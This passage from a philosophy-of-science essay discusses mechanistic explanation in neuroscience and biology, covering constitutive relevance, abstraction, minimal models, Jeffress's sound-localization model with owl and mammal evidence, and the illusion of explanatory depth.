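If the mechanism is responsible for recall in general, we still need a way to pick out the features that are relevant to a particular contrast. Mutual manipulability cannot do this, because it only tests whether something is a component of the mechanism. Kohár and Krickel instead look for the differences between the mechanism for P and the mechanism for P′. They borrow edit distance from computer science, where it means the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another. For example, turning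 "dogged" into "froggy" takes four changes, if each change inserts, replaces or deletes one letter. Similarly, we can ask what we would have to change in a mechanism that retrieves a word in one second to get one that takes three.

Kohár and Krickel also use the comparison to answer what they call the "vertical" version of the charge. The critic asks whether an explanation that already includes every relevant component would improve if we added the components of those components, and so on down to quarks. Kohár and Krickel think that the activity of the hippocampus is clearly relevant to spatial memory and that interactions between quarks are clearly not, so relevance must end somewhere in between. By their comparison, we don't need to look inside a component that has the same make-up in both mechanisms. The walls of the container repel molecules in much the same way whether the gas is hot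 or cold, so we can leave those forces out when explaining why the pressure rises.

This solves the problem only for components that are the same in both cases. If a person's link to "sextant" is stronger on one day than on another, then presumably their synapses differ too, as do the molecules in those synapses and the particles in those molecules. Since the two mechanisms differ at every level, we can't decide where to stop by comparing them. We would need a further reason for stopping at a particular level, perhaps that once we know how strong the link is, it makes no difference how the synapses produce that strength.

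Craver does not claim to have solved this part of the problem. Siegel and Craver (2023) ask whether there is a correct level at which a constitutive explanation should stop. They mention several ideas philosophers have developed for etiological explanations, such as choosing causes that are proportional to their effects, and call it "an open question" how far these ideas can be adapted. So mechanists have answered the charge that, on their view, any added detail improves an explanation, but they have only partly answered the same charge about detail from ever lower levels.

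### Checking that nothing is missing

In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu (2015) objects that mechanists list what an explanation should include, but even a perfect definition of completeness would not tell a scientist whether a particular explanation meets it. He proposes testing for completeness by simulation. Researchers build a mathematical model of the components, activities and organization that the explanation describes, give their properties realistic values, and check whether the model produces the phenomenon. If it does, those components are enough to produce the phenomenon; otherwise, something is missing or wrong.

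Hodgkin and Huxley did something similar when they calculated the impulse from their measured conductances. A psychologist could do the same with the crossword example by measuring a person's S, θ and k and predicting how long they would take to recall the word. If the model predicted one second and the person consistently took three, the explanation would be incomplete or contain an error.

Researchers can run this test without a finished list of the relevant factors. But it tests only sufficiency, so it addresses the "all" in "all and only" and not the "only". A model with a superfluous component can still pass. Success also shows only that a mechanism of this kind could produce the phenomenon, and the brain might use a different one. We still have to say how closely the output must match the phenomenon. A simulation that retrieves the right word after ten seconds passes if the question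 is why people recall the word at all, but fails if the question is why they take one second. Baetu's test therefore seems more useful as a supplement to Craver and Kaplan's definition than as a replacement for it.

### Choosing the parts

All of this assumes that we know what the parts of a mechanism are. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that mechanists have not justified this assumption. Her example is a nerve cell's capacity to release neurotransmitter from one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook explanation, the arriving molecules set off an impulse that travels along the cell. Calcium then enters at the far end, where small sacs merge with the membrane and release neurotransmitter.

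Franklin-Hall invents three bad alternatives. Each describes organized parts and gets from the input to the output:

- The first cites a side effect. She supposes that the membrane vibrates slightly whenever neurotransmitter binds, and that this has no effect on what follows. The model goes from binding to vibration, and from vibration to the entry of calcium.
- The second divides the cell into four chunks, each about a quarter of its length. The first chunk changes the state of the second, and so on, until the last one releases neurotransmitter.
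- The third describes every atom.

The first model wrongly represents a correlation as causal. Many mechanists, including Craver, would exclude this model by adopting James Woodward's theory of causation, on which a cause is a factor that one could in principle manipulate to change an effect. Franklin-Hall finds this perfectly reasonable but observes that the theory is not specifically about mechanisms. Salmon-completeness also excludes the vibration, provided we already know that it makes no difference.

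The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Under Craver's criteria, scientists must be able to detect a genuine component by several independent methods and manipulate it to affect other things. The component must also be physiologically plausible and have reasonably stable properties. Franklin-Hall argues that a quarter-neuron meets all four conditions. Instruments can detect its properties, and a change in one quarter affects the next. Quarters are physiologically plausible because healthy cells have them, and the properties that matter for passing on the signal are about as stable as the behaviour of the whole cell. Quarter-neurons also pass the mutual manipulability test, because stimulating one can make the cell release neurotransmitter, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitter changes the state of each quarter.

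Mechanists could instead say that the right parts are the ones scientists recognize. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. This answer may be accurate, but it does not explain what makes the scientists' choice of parts right.

She thinks the atomic model makes the stopping problem especially awkward for mechanists. They believe that describing a system's parts improves an explanation, so they need a reason why describing the parts of those parts would not improve it further. Many of them recommend describing a system one level down, but they define levels by components, so this advice is no use until they have said what a component is.

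Franklin-Hall wrote before Craver and Kaplan's reply, which gives mechanists a partial answer about the quarter-neurons. Her four-chunk model does not include what would happen if someone blocked the sodium channels, so it has fewer relevant details than the textbook explanation and less explanatory force. That is a reason to prefer the textbook explanation, but it is unrelated to the boundaries of the parts. An opponent could describe how each quarter would respond to every drug and every change in voltage. The resulting model would contain a lot of relevant information about a very strange set of parts, and Salmon-completeness would give us no reason to reject it.

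Mechanists have continued to revise their account of what makes something a component of a mechanism. Siegel and Craver acknowledge that simple interventions can mislead. Suppose researchers want to know which brain regions help people complete a memory from a partial cue. A region may become active during the task only because it receives signals from a region that matters. Removing a region may impair memory because the tissue next to it swells. Stimulating a region may bring back a memory because the stimulation spreads to neighbouring regions.

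Craver and colleagues responded to critics of mutual manipulability by proposing that a component is something causally between a mechanism's input and its output. Other researchers argued in 2022 that the revised test works in practice and can help settle where cognition begins and ends. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) objects that it makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, when the original aim was to describe a non-causal relation. The revision also leaves Franklin-Hall's objection to the choice of parts unanswered, because a quarter-neuron is also causally between the cell's input and its output. That objection matters less for the nerve impulse, where physiologists agree that ion channels are parts of the mechanism, than for recall, where there is no comparable agreement.

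## Whether leaving out detail can improve an explanation

Craver and Kaplan hold that irrelevant details add nothing to an explanation, and some philosophers hold that they make it worse. These philosophers usually start from Hilary Putnam's example of a peg and a hole. A rigid peg one inch square in cross-section will not go through a round hole one inch in diameter, because the peg measures about 1.41 inches from corner to corner. Putnam compared this geometrical explanation with a deduction from the laws of physics and the positions of all the molecules in the peg and the board. A powerful enough computer could deduce that the peg would get stuck, but Putnam thought the deduction would explain this badly, if at all.

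The list leaves out a fact about other pegs, which is that any rigid object of the same size and shape would also get stuck, whether it was oak or steel. It contains everything about this peg that the geometrical explanation contains, including the shape, since anyone could work out the diagonal from the positions of the molecules. But it describes only one arrangement of molecules out of an enormous number, and it doesn't show that the corners, rather than the grain of the wood, stop the peg.

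Sober replied that the molecular details may bore Putnam but interest somebody else, and that an explanation doesn't fail because it is longer than the listener wanted. He is right about length, but the list of molecular details also leaves out the fact about other pegs.

### Detail in the "if" clause

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley (2018) accounts for this by dividing an explanation into a base and a link. The base states the particular circumstances, which in the peg example are the facts about this peg and this board. The link is a conditional that connects those circumstances to the outcome, such as "If a rigid oak peg is one inch square, it will not go through a one-inch round hole".

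Removing a detail from the base always loses information, but removing one from the "if" clause of the link adds information, because the conditional then covers more cases. Deleting "oak", for example, gives a claim about all rigid pegs, which implies the claim about oak pegs but is not implied by it. The molecular explanation goes wrong in the link, because its conditional applies only to objects with exactly that arrangement of molecules. So on Bradley's view, omitting detail improves an explanation only when it adds information, as it does in the "if" clause.

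This also helps distinguish useful abstractions from filler words. Bradley points out that one can generalize "Cyanide kills" in two ways. One can replace "cyanide" with a wider family of chemicals, which gives a stronger claim that might be false, or with "poison", which gives an empty claim if "poison" just means anything that harms living things. Filler words such as "encode" are empty in the same way.

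Bradley's view that the base should contain as much detail as possible is harder to accept. On this view, we would improve an explanation of Socrates' death by adding that he held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. Bradley defends this by imagining a deity who gives the antidote to anyone who drinks with the right hand. Someone who believed in this deity would be puzzled by the death until they heard about the left hand. Bradley accepts that, by this reasoning, anything can explain anything given suitable background beliefs. But there is no such deity, and the hand made no difference to whether Socrates died. Craver and Kaplan's definition would exclude this detail, which seems right.

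### Weakening the premises

Michael Strevens would remove detail from the base as well. His "kairetic" account is a procedure for finding what made a difference to an event. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the procedure starts with premises about all the physical influences on the event, from which one can deduce that it happened. The deduction has to run from causes to effects. One then deletes every premise the deduction doesn't need, and weakens the rest as far as possible while the event can still be deduced from them.

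Suppose a rock breaks a window. The original premises give the rock's speed as 14.6 metres per second, along with its mass, its spin, the properties of the glass and the pull of the Moon, which very slightly affects how the glass breaks. We can delete the Moon's pull, because the other premises still entail that the window breaks. We can't delete the speed, since a stationary rock wouldn't break the window. But if 8 metres per second is enough to break this pane, we can replace "14.6" with "at least 8". We stop when the premises would no longer entail that the window breaks if we weakened them further. To explain why the glass broke into precisely these pieces, we would have to keep the exact speed and the spin.

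The result resembles a Salmon-complete explanation, but Strevens gives a method for finding the difference-makers, where Craver and Kaplan give only a definition.

However, the method as described so far can weaken premises too much. A sonic boom can also break a window, so the breakage follows just as well from the weaker premise "Either a rock hit the window hard or a sonic boom shook it" as from "A rock hit the window hard". The method therefore seems to favour the weaker premise, though nobody would think it the better explanation. Strevens rules it out by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways a premise could be true must be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. A rock at 14 metres per second is close to a rock at 15, and one can pass smoothly between them, but rocks and sonic booms are too far apart.

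This requirement causes trouble for explanations outside physics. An old cash register with gears and a modern one with transistors may both add the rightmost column first and carry. "It carries digits from column to column" looks like a good explanation of why either register gives the right total, but the requirement rules it out because gears and transistors are physically about as different as rocks and sonic booms. Strevens responds that scientists often put part of a causal story into a "framework", meaning they assume that some component does its job and explain only the rest. If we assume that something in the register adds single digits, the requirement no longer applies to that component, and the explanation is acceptable relative to the framework.

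But Strevens also thinks that we could in principle deepen such an explanation by spelling out the framework's assumptions. In many psychological explanations, one assumption is that the brain can somehow perform each step. So although his procedure is one of the main arguments for omitting detail, he concludes that a functional explanation in psychology is acceptable as it stands and that neuroscience could still improve it, which is not far from Craver's view.

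### When a coarse variable is enough

In the crossword example, we could not decide where to stop adding detail by comparing mechanisms, because a stronger and a weaker link presumably differ at every level. James Woodward's work on causal explanation suggests a reason to stop at the strength of the link. A coarse variable screens off finer ones from an effect if, once its value is given, the finer ones make no further difference to that effect.

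The standard illustration is the relation between temperature and molecules. In an ideal gas, the pressure on the walls of a given container depends on the molecules' speeds only through the average of their squares, and the temperature is proportional to the same average. Replacing two molecules moving at 100 and 800 metres per second with two moving at 400 and 700 changes neither the temperature nor the pressure, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² are both 65. The molecules can move in a vast number of ways that give the same temperature, and nearly all of these are equivalent for explaining the pressure.

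The speeds of the molecules are still relevant to the pressure, since doubling every speed would quadruple it. But that change would also raise the temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about the pressure from each molecule's speed. In the crossword example, if receptors affect recall only by changing the ceiling S, then once we know S, details about the receptors don't help us predict how long it takes to recall the word. We can therefore leave the receptors out of the explanation, even though removing enough of them would prevent recall.

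"Nearly all" is necessary because the molecules could all happen to be flying at one wall, which would put far higher pressure on that wall than on the others. Such arrangements are so rare that they hardly matter for gases. More importantly, screening off is relative to an effect. The temperature screens off the individual molecules from the pressure, but not from the zigzag path of a particular speck of smoke, which depends on which molecules hit it and when.

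Sober could also object that screening off shows only that we can leave out the molecules without making the explanation worse, not that leaving them out makes it better. This is correct for the base of the explanation. But "A gas at this temperature and density has this pressure, whatever its molecules are doing individually" is a further fact that an inventory of molecules does not contain. As with the peg, the improvement comes from a more general conditional.

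To use this in psychology, researchers need a variable that does for the brain what temperature does for a gas, and they have to test whether it screens off the lower-level details. Link strength does so in the crossword example only because synapses in the toy model can't affect recall any other way. In a real brain, two links of equal strength might depend on different synapses. If one set tired faster than the other, the person might recall one of the words more slowly on the third attempt.

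### Organization without the parts

Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that biologists can explain how a mechanism behaves by describing how its parts are connected, while leaving out most details of the parts themselves. Their main example is research on network motifs, which are small patterns of connection that occur in gene networks much more often than chance would predict.

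One such motif is the feedforward loop, in which one gene affects another both directly and through an intermediary. In the version relevant here, an outside signal activates protein X, which then switches on the gene for protein Y. The gene for protein Z switches on only if active X is present and enough Y has built up. The direct route from X to Z is therefore faster than the route through Y.

*Detection of persistent signals and its relation to coherent feedforward loops* (2018) uses an idealized model of this loop, in which X responds to the signal instantly and each gene has a sharp threshold. Let Y also stand for the level at which the second protein would eventually settle, K for the level that the third gene requires, and α for the rate at which the cell loses the protein. After t minutes of signal, the second protein has reached Y(1 − e^(−αt)). Setting this equal to K and solving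 for the time gives the delay before the cell starts to make Z:

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Y)]

Suppose the cell loses half of its Y every 30 minutes, so that α is about 0.023 per minute, and that K is half of Y's final level. Then T is 30 minutes. A 20-minute signal brings Y to only 37% of its final level, so the cell never starts making Z. If the signal lasts two hours, production of Z begins after 30 minutes and continues for 90. It stops as soon as the signal ends, because X becomes inactive at once. If K were 90% of Y's final level instead, signals of up to about 100 minutes would not trigger production.

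Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, found this pattern of delay in the system that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. They suggest that the delay helps cells filter out fluctuations in their surroundings, and that similar loops may do the same in organisms from bacteria to humans.

The formula for T is the same as in the crossword example, except for the letters, so it does not depend on whether the rising quantity is a protein or the activation of a word. This supports Levy and Bechtel's claim that one can understand such behaviour without knowing what the parts are made of, although for recall the formula is only as accurate as the toy model.

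Several biologists have questioned how much the pattern of connections explains. In *Network motifs*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) studied a motif in which two genes each regulate the same two others, and concluded that structure does not determine function. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* makes the point more generally, using nearly 17 million simulated three-gene circuits that share only 104 patterns of connection. Every pattern could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 could perform more than a hundred. To know what a circuit does, one also needs to know how each gene combines its inputs. If the third gene in the feedforward loop needed either X or Y rather than both, the cell would make Z even in response to brief signals.

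Reacting immediately when a signal ends may not be a general property of the loop either. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2025) uses a more detailed model that includes how strongly the proteins bind. In that model, the loop delays the response both when the signal starts and when it ends, by amounts that depend on the parameters. So the simple model, by using sharp thresholds, left out something that affects the behaviour.

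Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, reply that structure does determine function if we define function more coarsely. They measure general features of a circuit's behaviour, such as the variety of cycles it can fall into, rather than which genes end up on or off. This seems fair, but the coarser function is not the one that made the feedforward loop interesting. To explain why a cell ignores brief signals, we need the connections, the rule for combining inputs and some facts about thresholds and rates. We can still omit a great deal of detail, namely the identities and structures of the molecules.

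Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, extend the argument from connections to concentrations. One of their examples is the daily clock of certain bacteria, which has three main proteins. One protein gains and loses phosphate groups over a day. The proportions of its different forms indicate the time, so the structure of a single molecule would not reveal it. They regard explanations like this as a reason to broaden the notion of a mechanism rather than to abandon it.

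### Minimal models

The explanations so far use abstraction, meaning they leave things out. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice focus more on idealization, where a model includes something its users know to be false. In 2014 they discussed a model of fluids in which imaginary particles, all moving at the same speed, hop between points on a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another by simple rules. No real fluid works this way, but averaged over large areas, the particles flow through a pipe as water or oil would, fastest in the middle and hardly moving at the walls.

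Batterman and Rice argue that this model explains why fluids with very different molecules flow alike, though it should explain nothing if models explain by describing a system's parts accurately. They say it explains because physicists can show separately that the differences between water, oil and hopping particles do not affect large-scale flow. Physicists can show this by averaging over small regions, then over larger ones, until the differences disappear. Batterman and Rice call this kind of model a minimal model. Describing the molecules of each fluid more accurately would not improve its explanation.

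Marc Lange objected in 2015 that the argument may turn out to be a version of the view it opposes. Collisions between the imaginary particles, like those between real molecules, conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, for example, and these shared features appear to explain the flow. If so, the model explains flow by describing real fluids correctly in the few respects that matter, and its false parts are harmless.

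Bradley doubts that there is much to explain. He compares Batterman's question to the old puzzle of how two things can share a property, and is inclined to answer that each of them simply has it. That seems too quick, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if water and oil flowed alike for unrelated reasons. Bradley's own account suggests a better answer, which is that a fluid flows as water and oil do if its particles conserve number and momentum and meet a few other conditions. This statement sets very few conditions and covers all the fluids at once.

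### Canonical computations

Mazviita Chirimuuta applied the idea of a minimal model to neuroscience, also in 2014. Her examples are canonical neural computations, operations that many brain circuits carry out on different inputs. The best known is divisive normalization, in which the response of each nerve cell is divided by the combined activity of a group of cells. A common form of the equation is

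R_j = γ D_jⁿ / (σⁿ + Σ_k D_kⁿ)

where R_j is the firing rate of cell j and D_j is its drive, meaning how strongly the stimulus excites it. The sum runs over the drives of all the cells in the group, including cell j. The constant γ sets the highest possible firing rate, σ determines how much drive a cell needs before its response begins to level off, and n makes the response more or less steep.

Let γ be 100 impulses per second, σ be 10 and n be 2. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex responds to vertical stripes, and a pattern of vertical stripes gives it a drive of 30 and leaves the other cells undriven. It fires at 100 × 900/(100 + 900), or 90 impulses per second. Now add horizontal stripes, which drive a second cell at 30. The first cell's rate falls to 100 × 900/(100 + 900 + 900), or about 47, although its own drive has not changed. If both sets of stripes are strengthened until the drives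 double to 60, the rate rises only to about 49. The cell's rate reflects how strong the vertical stripes are compared with the rest of the scene, and barely depends on the overall strength.

Neuroscientists have used the equation to describe vision, attention and fruit flies' sense of smell, and the circuits involved do not all divide in the same way. Chirimuuta argues that the biophysics of any one circuit therefore cannot explain why so many of them normalize. She explains it by how normalization helps nerve cells carry information. A nerve cell can only fire so fast, and dividing its response by the activity of the group lets it use its limited range to signal differences that matter, in a dim scene as well as a bright one. She regards this as a distinct kind of explanation, not a mechanism sketch.

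Miłkowski replies that a canonical computation describes what needs to be explained but does not explain it. The normalization equation describes how a cell's response depends on the drives, and neuroscientists then have to find out what in the circuit produces that dependence. On this view the equation, like the gas law, describes a relationship without explaining it.

The reply works for some questions and not for others. The equation does not explain how this circuit divides, which requires an answer about synapses. But it does partly explain why the cell fired less when the horizontal stripes appeared, even though its own drive was the same, because it implies that other cells' activity lowers the response. Researchers can check this by silencing those cells. To the extent that the equation survives such tests, it describes a causal relation between parts of the brain, which is the kind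 of thing mechanists ask for. Chirimuuta's question of why this operation is so widespread resembles the question of why the eye-movement network integrates, which Bechtel and Shagrir answered by looking at what the computation is for. Miłkowski's point does not count against that kind of answer, although one could ask for evidence that normalization became common because it is efficient.

### What the two camps still dispute

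Boone and Piccinini deny that any of this takes us beyond mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Abstraction* they argue that a general phenomenon requires a general description of what produces it, so identifying the right components, causal powers and organization involves abstraction. For example, the feedforward loop explains why cells of many species ignore brief signals. If that explanation mentioned the proteins that *E. coli* uses for arabinose, it would be false of nearly all the other cells. A mechanist can therefore accept that adding detail sometimes makes an explanation worse.

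Most of the authors discussed here now agree that scientists may leave out details that make no difference to what they are explaining, and that which details those are depends on the question. Bradley is an exception, since he wants all the details in the base. Defenders of abstraction mostly accept that the parts of a mechanism matter when someone asks how a particular system does what it does.

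Part of the remaining disagreement is about classification, and little seems to depend on it. Levy and Bechtel want to broaden the notion of a mechanism to include explanations that concern only connections or concentrations, while Chirimuuta prefers to recognize a separate kind of explanation.

The more important question is whether an abstract explanation can be complete. Suppose researchers showed that, given the strength of a link, lower-level details make no further difference to how people recall words. Craver could say that neuroscience would still deepen the explanation by letting us answer further questions, such as how a drug would affect recall. Woodward's approach suggests that the question about the drug is separate and that the original explanation was already complete. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the general question of how far a good explanation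 of a cognitive capacity has to match what is known about the brain is highly disputed.

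## A mechanism that could produce a capacity and the one that does

An explanation that passes Baetu's simulation test may still describe a mechanism that the system does not use. Craver grades explanations by the evidence for them as well as by their detail. A how-possibly explanation describes parts and activities that would produce the capacity if the system had them, but there is little evidence that it does. A how-actually explanation describes the parts and activities that do produce the capacity. How-plausibly explanations fall between the two. They are more or less consistent with what researchers know about the system's parts but have not been shown to be right.

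Craver's simplest example is a slide rule, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which multiplies well but not in the way most people do. A programmer could also simulate part of the visual system in the programming language LISP without believing that the brain performs LISP's basic operations. In the 1980s, designers of neural networks claimed that their models were more plausible than earlier programs because the models' units resembled nerve cells and their changing connections resembled synapses. Later debate showed that the resemblance was loose, which made the models less plausible as explanations.

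An explanation can be detailed and still be wrong, as Weiskopf's objection to Craver's other scale implied. A complete blueprint of a slide rule does not explain how people do arithmetic, while the far less detailed "People recall the times table and carry" is roughly right for many people.

### Same answers and same process

Jerry Fodor drew a related distinction in 1968 for computer models of the mind. A model is weakly equivalent to its target if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also produces them by the same process. Cummins's two multiplying machines are weakly but not strongly equivalent, since they return the same products by different methods.

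The simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler later divided the weaker relation into two kinds. A model may reproduce only the data its designers already had, or it may also predict new data. Predicting new data is harder, but neither kind of success guarantees that the model's parts work as the target's parts do.

Strong equivalence depends on how finely we describe the process. The cash register with gears and the one with transistors use the same process if we describe it as adding and carrying, but not if we describe how each adds two digits. Someone who claims that a model works "the same way" as the brain should therefore say at what level of detail.

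### The delay between the ears

People can tell roughly where a sound comes from without looking. One cue they use, mainly for low-pitched sounds, is that a sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left.

We can calculate how large this delay gets by treating the head as a sphere of radius a, with the ears at opposite ends of a diameter, and assuming the sound comes from far away, directly to the right. After reaching the right ear, the sound travels a further distance a to draw level with the centre of the head, then πa/2, a quarter of the way round the head, to the left ear. If a is 8.75 centimetres, the extra distance is about 22.5 centimetres, which sound travelling at 343 metres per second covers in about 660 microseconds.

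For a source at an angle θ from straight ahead, measured in radians, the same reasoning gives

delay = (a/c)(θ + sin θ),

where c is the speed of sound. A source 30 degrees to the right gives a delay of about 260 microseconds, and one a single degree to the right gives about 9. The formula is an approximation that works best for high frequencies. Long sound waves bend around the head differently, and for low tones the largest delay is nearer 770 microseconds. Under good conditions people can detect delays of about 10 microseconds, although a nerve impulse lasts around a thousand.

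In Marr's terms, this is the computational level. We know that the listener has to work out the direction, and why the delay indicates it. The same account applies to any animal that uses this cue, with a different value of a. But many procedures could turn a delay into a direction.

### Jeffress's proposal

In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism for locating sounds. It needs two kinds of parts. Delay lines are nerve fibres of different lengths, so impulses take longer to reach the end of some than others. Coincidence detectors are cells that fire most when impulses from the two ears arrive together.

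Suppose the sound comes from 30 degrees to the right, so that the right ear's impulses start 260 microseconds early. One cell in a row of detectors has a fibre from the right ear that is 1.3 millimetres longer than its fibre from the left. If impulses travel at 5 metres per second, the extra length delays the right ear's impulses by 260 microseconds. The two sets of impulses then reach this cell together, and it fires more than its neighbours. When a sound comes from straight ahead, a cell with fibres of equal length fires most. The row is therefore a map, in which the position of the most active cell indicates the direction of the sound.

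Jeffress had no recordings from such cells, but his proposal was a very good how-possibly explanation because it had no filler words at the points that mattered and anyone could check on paper that it would work.

### The barn owl

Barn owls can catch mice in the dark by hearing alone. In 1981 Andrew Moiseff and Masakazu Konishi played sounds to owls through earphones, varying only the delay between the ears. How far the owls turned their heads depended on the delay.

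Catherine Carr and Konishi then looked for the parts Jeffress had proposed in the nucleus laminaris, the first place in the owl's brainstem where signals from the two ears meet. In work published in 1988 and 1990, they found that fibres from one ear enter at the top of this structure and fibres from the other at the bottom. At deeper recording sites, impulses from one ear arrived later and impulses from the other arrived earlier. The cells in between responded most when the signals from the two sides coincided.

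Anatomy and timing alone could not show that the owl used this circuit. Terry Takahashi, Moiseff and Konishi had tested this in 1984 by injecting a local anaesthetic into one or the other of the two structures that relay signals from the ear. When they numbed the one that feeds the nucleus laminaris, cells further along changed their response to delays but not to differences in loudness. Numbing the other changed the cells' response to loudness differences but not to delays. Together, the evidence made Jeffress's proposal close to a how-actually explanation for the owl.

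### Mammals

For a long time textbooks said that mammals, including people, use the same mechanism, and some evidence supported this. Mammals compare input from the two ears in a part of the brainstem called the medial superior olive, where cells behave like coincidence detectors. In 1993 Philip Smith, Philip Joris and Tom Yin traced fibres in cats and found that some of those from the opposite ear were arranged like delay lines.

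In 2001 David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported recordings from guinea pigs that did not fit Jeffress's map. Jeffress's proposal implies that the cells' preferred delays should cover the range that the animal's head can produce, but most of the guinea pigs' cells preferred delays outside that range. The preferred delay also depended on the pitch a cell was tuned to, and was typically about an eighth of a cycle of the sound wave. For a tone of 250 cycles per second, that is 500 microseconds, which is more than a guinea pig's head can produce.

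Such cells would make a poor map, but their firing changes steeply with direction for sounds near straight ahead. McAlpine and his colleagues proposed that the brain uses two broad groups of cells, one in each half, each responding more strongly to sounds from the opposite side. The brain would then judge direction from how active the two groups are, not from which individual cell fires most.

The origin of the preferred delays is a separate question, and researchers have given several answers. In 2002 Antje Brand and colleagues blocked inhibition, the signals that make a cell less likely to fire, in the medial superior olive of gerbils. The cells' preferred delays moved towards zero, which suggested that well-timed inhibition, rather than fibre length, sets them. Marcel van der Heijden and colleagues recorded from inside such cells in 2013 and concluded instead that the timing of the excitatory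 signals from the two ears determines the preference. Tom Franken and colleagues reported in 2015 that none of the existing models fitted their recordings from gerbils. In their account, detecting coincidences takes time, and part of the delay comes from the cell's electrical properties interacting with the signals it has just received.

These experiments have not produced an agreed account of mammalian hearing. The evidence against a complete Jeffress map is strong for small mammals at low frequencies. It is weaker for people, because nobody can record from single cells in the human brainstem in the same way. In 2004 Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated that the most efficient arrangement depends on head size and sound frequency, so people might use two groups for very low tones and something more like a map for higher ones. But an animal may not have the most efficient arrangement. In 2008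 Christine Köppl and Carr found that chickens have a map, although the calculation favours two groups for their small heads and the low frequencies they use.

Birds and mammals probably evolved eardrums independently, so there was little reason to expect their circuits for locating sounds to match. Researchers had correctly described what the brain computes and had confirmed in one species a mechanism that could compute it, but this did not establish that guinea pigs or people used the same mechanism. Still, for decades, the statement "We know the general mechanism by which animals locate sounds" would have seemed safe.

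Someone could defend the statement by making it more general. Owls and gerbils both detect coincidences between signals from the two ears, with some internal delay. This is probably true, and it is enough to explain how either animal can use timing to tell whether a sound came from the left or the right. But it leaves out where the delay comes from and how the rest of the brain reads the result, and the animals seem to differ on both. If the statement is meant to include those details, it may be false of mammals.

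### What evidence separates the candidates

To choose between mechanisms that produce the same results, researchers need conditions in which the mechanisms would behave differently. Craver recommends finding out when a phenomenon fails to occur, how changes in background conditions alter it, and what happens in conditions that arise only in a laboratory. Brand created a condition of the last kind by blocking inhibition with a drug. If Jeffress's original proposal were right, the drug should not have shifted the preferred delays, because it does not change the length of any fibre.

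Errors can also help identify the mechanism a brain uses. Suppose a listener uses two groups of cells, which each fire 50 impulses per second for a sound straight ahead. For each degree that the sound moves to the right, the group in the left half of the brain gains one impulse per second and the group in the right half loses one. At 30 degrees the rates are 80 and 20, and the brain gets the direction by halving the difference. If the sound gets quieter and both rates halve to 40 and 10, the same calculation gives 15 degrees, so the sound should seem closer to the middle. If the brain used a map instead, the cell for 30 degrees would fire less but would still be the most active, so the sound should still seem to come from 30 degrees.

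Antje Ihlefeld, Nima Alamatsaz and Robert Shapley tested a prediction of this kind in 2019 and found that people did hear softer sounds as closer to the middle. This supports the two-group model in people, but not decisively. If the brain divided the difference by the total activity, as in the normalization equation, the two-group model would predict no shift. A map could also produce a shift if the brain assumes that sounds usually come from in front and relies more on this assumption when the signal is weak. Owls have a map, and Brian Fischer and José Luis Peña showed in 2011 that an assumption like this accounts for owls' tendency to underestimate how far to the side a sound is.

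Evidence from brain damage raises similar difficulties. In 1984 William Jenkins and Michael Merzenich damaged a small region of the auditory cortex on one side of cats' brains that responded to a narrow band of frequencies. The cats then had trouble locating sounds in that band, but only on the side opposite the damage. If the brain compared activity in its two halves, losing part of one half should cause trouble on both sides. In 2005 Christopher Stecker, Ian Harrington and John Middlebrooks proposed that each half of the cortex contains both groups of cells, which would fit the damage. The proposal is reasonable, but it also shows that researchers can often reconcile a model with one awkward result by changing a detail. The owl's case is therefore much stronger than any single experiment, because the evidence from anatomy, timing, intervention and behaviour all agrees.

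### The feeling of understanding

Readers who follow Jeffress's proposal can easily come away feeling that they understand how people locate sounds. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand how everyday things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. One example was a crossbow, with words and pictures showing what ratings of 1, 4 and 7 meant (Wilson, *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*). Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation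 and rated their understanding again.

People gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain. In two of the studies the drop was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence does not seem to explain all of it. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) found the illusion in second and fourth graders for devices but not for procedures.

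Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, repeated the experiment with devices and mental disorders. The average rating across the two fell from 3.59 to 3.03. In a second experiment, people who tried to explain disorders such as depression lowered their ratings from 2.98 to 2.31. Ratings hardly changed among people who only listed the disorders' features, going from 2.97 to 3.02. Describing something apparently doesn't show people that they can't explain how it works.

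*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports the most important complication. In three preregistered experiments, people also lowered their ratings for things they had not been asked to explain. Trying to explain a helicopter, for example, made them less confident about zippers. In two of the experiments, a control group copied out an irrelevant text instead, and their ratings also fell, but by less. The original result has held up, but part of the drop comes from being asked twice, and part may come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap.

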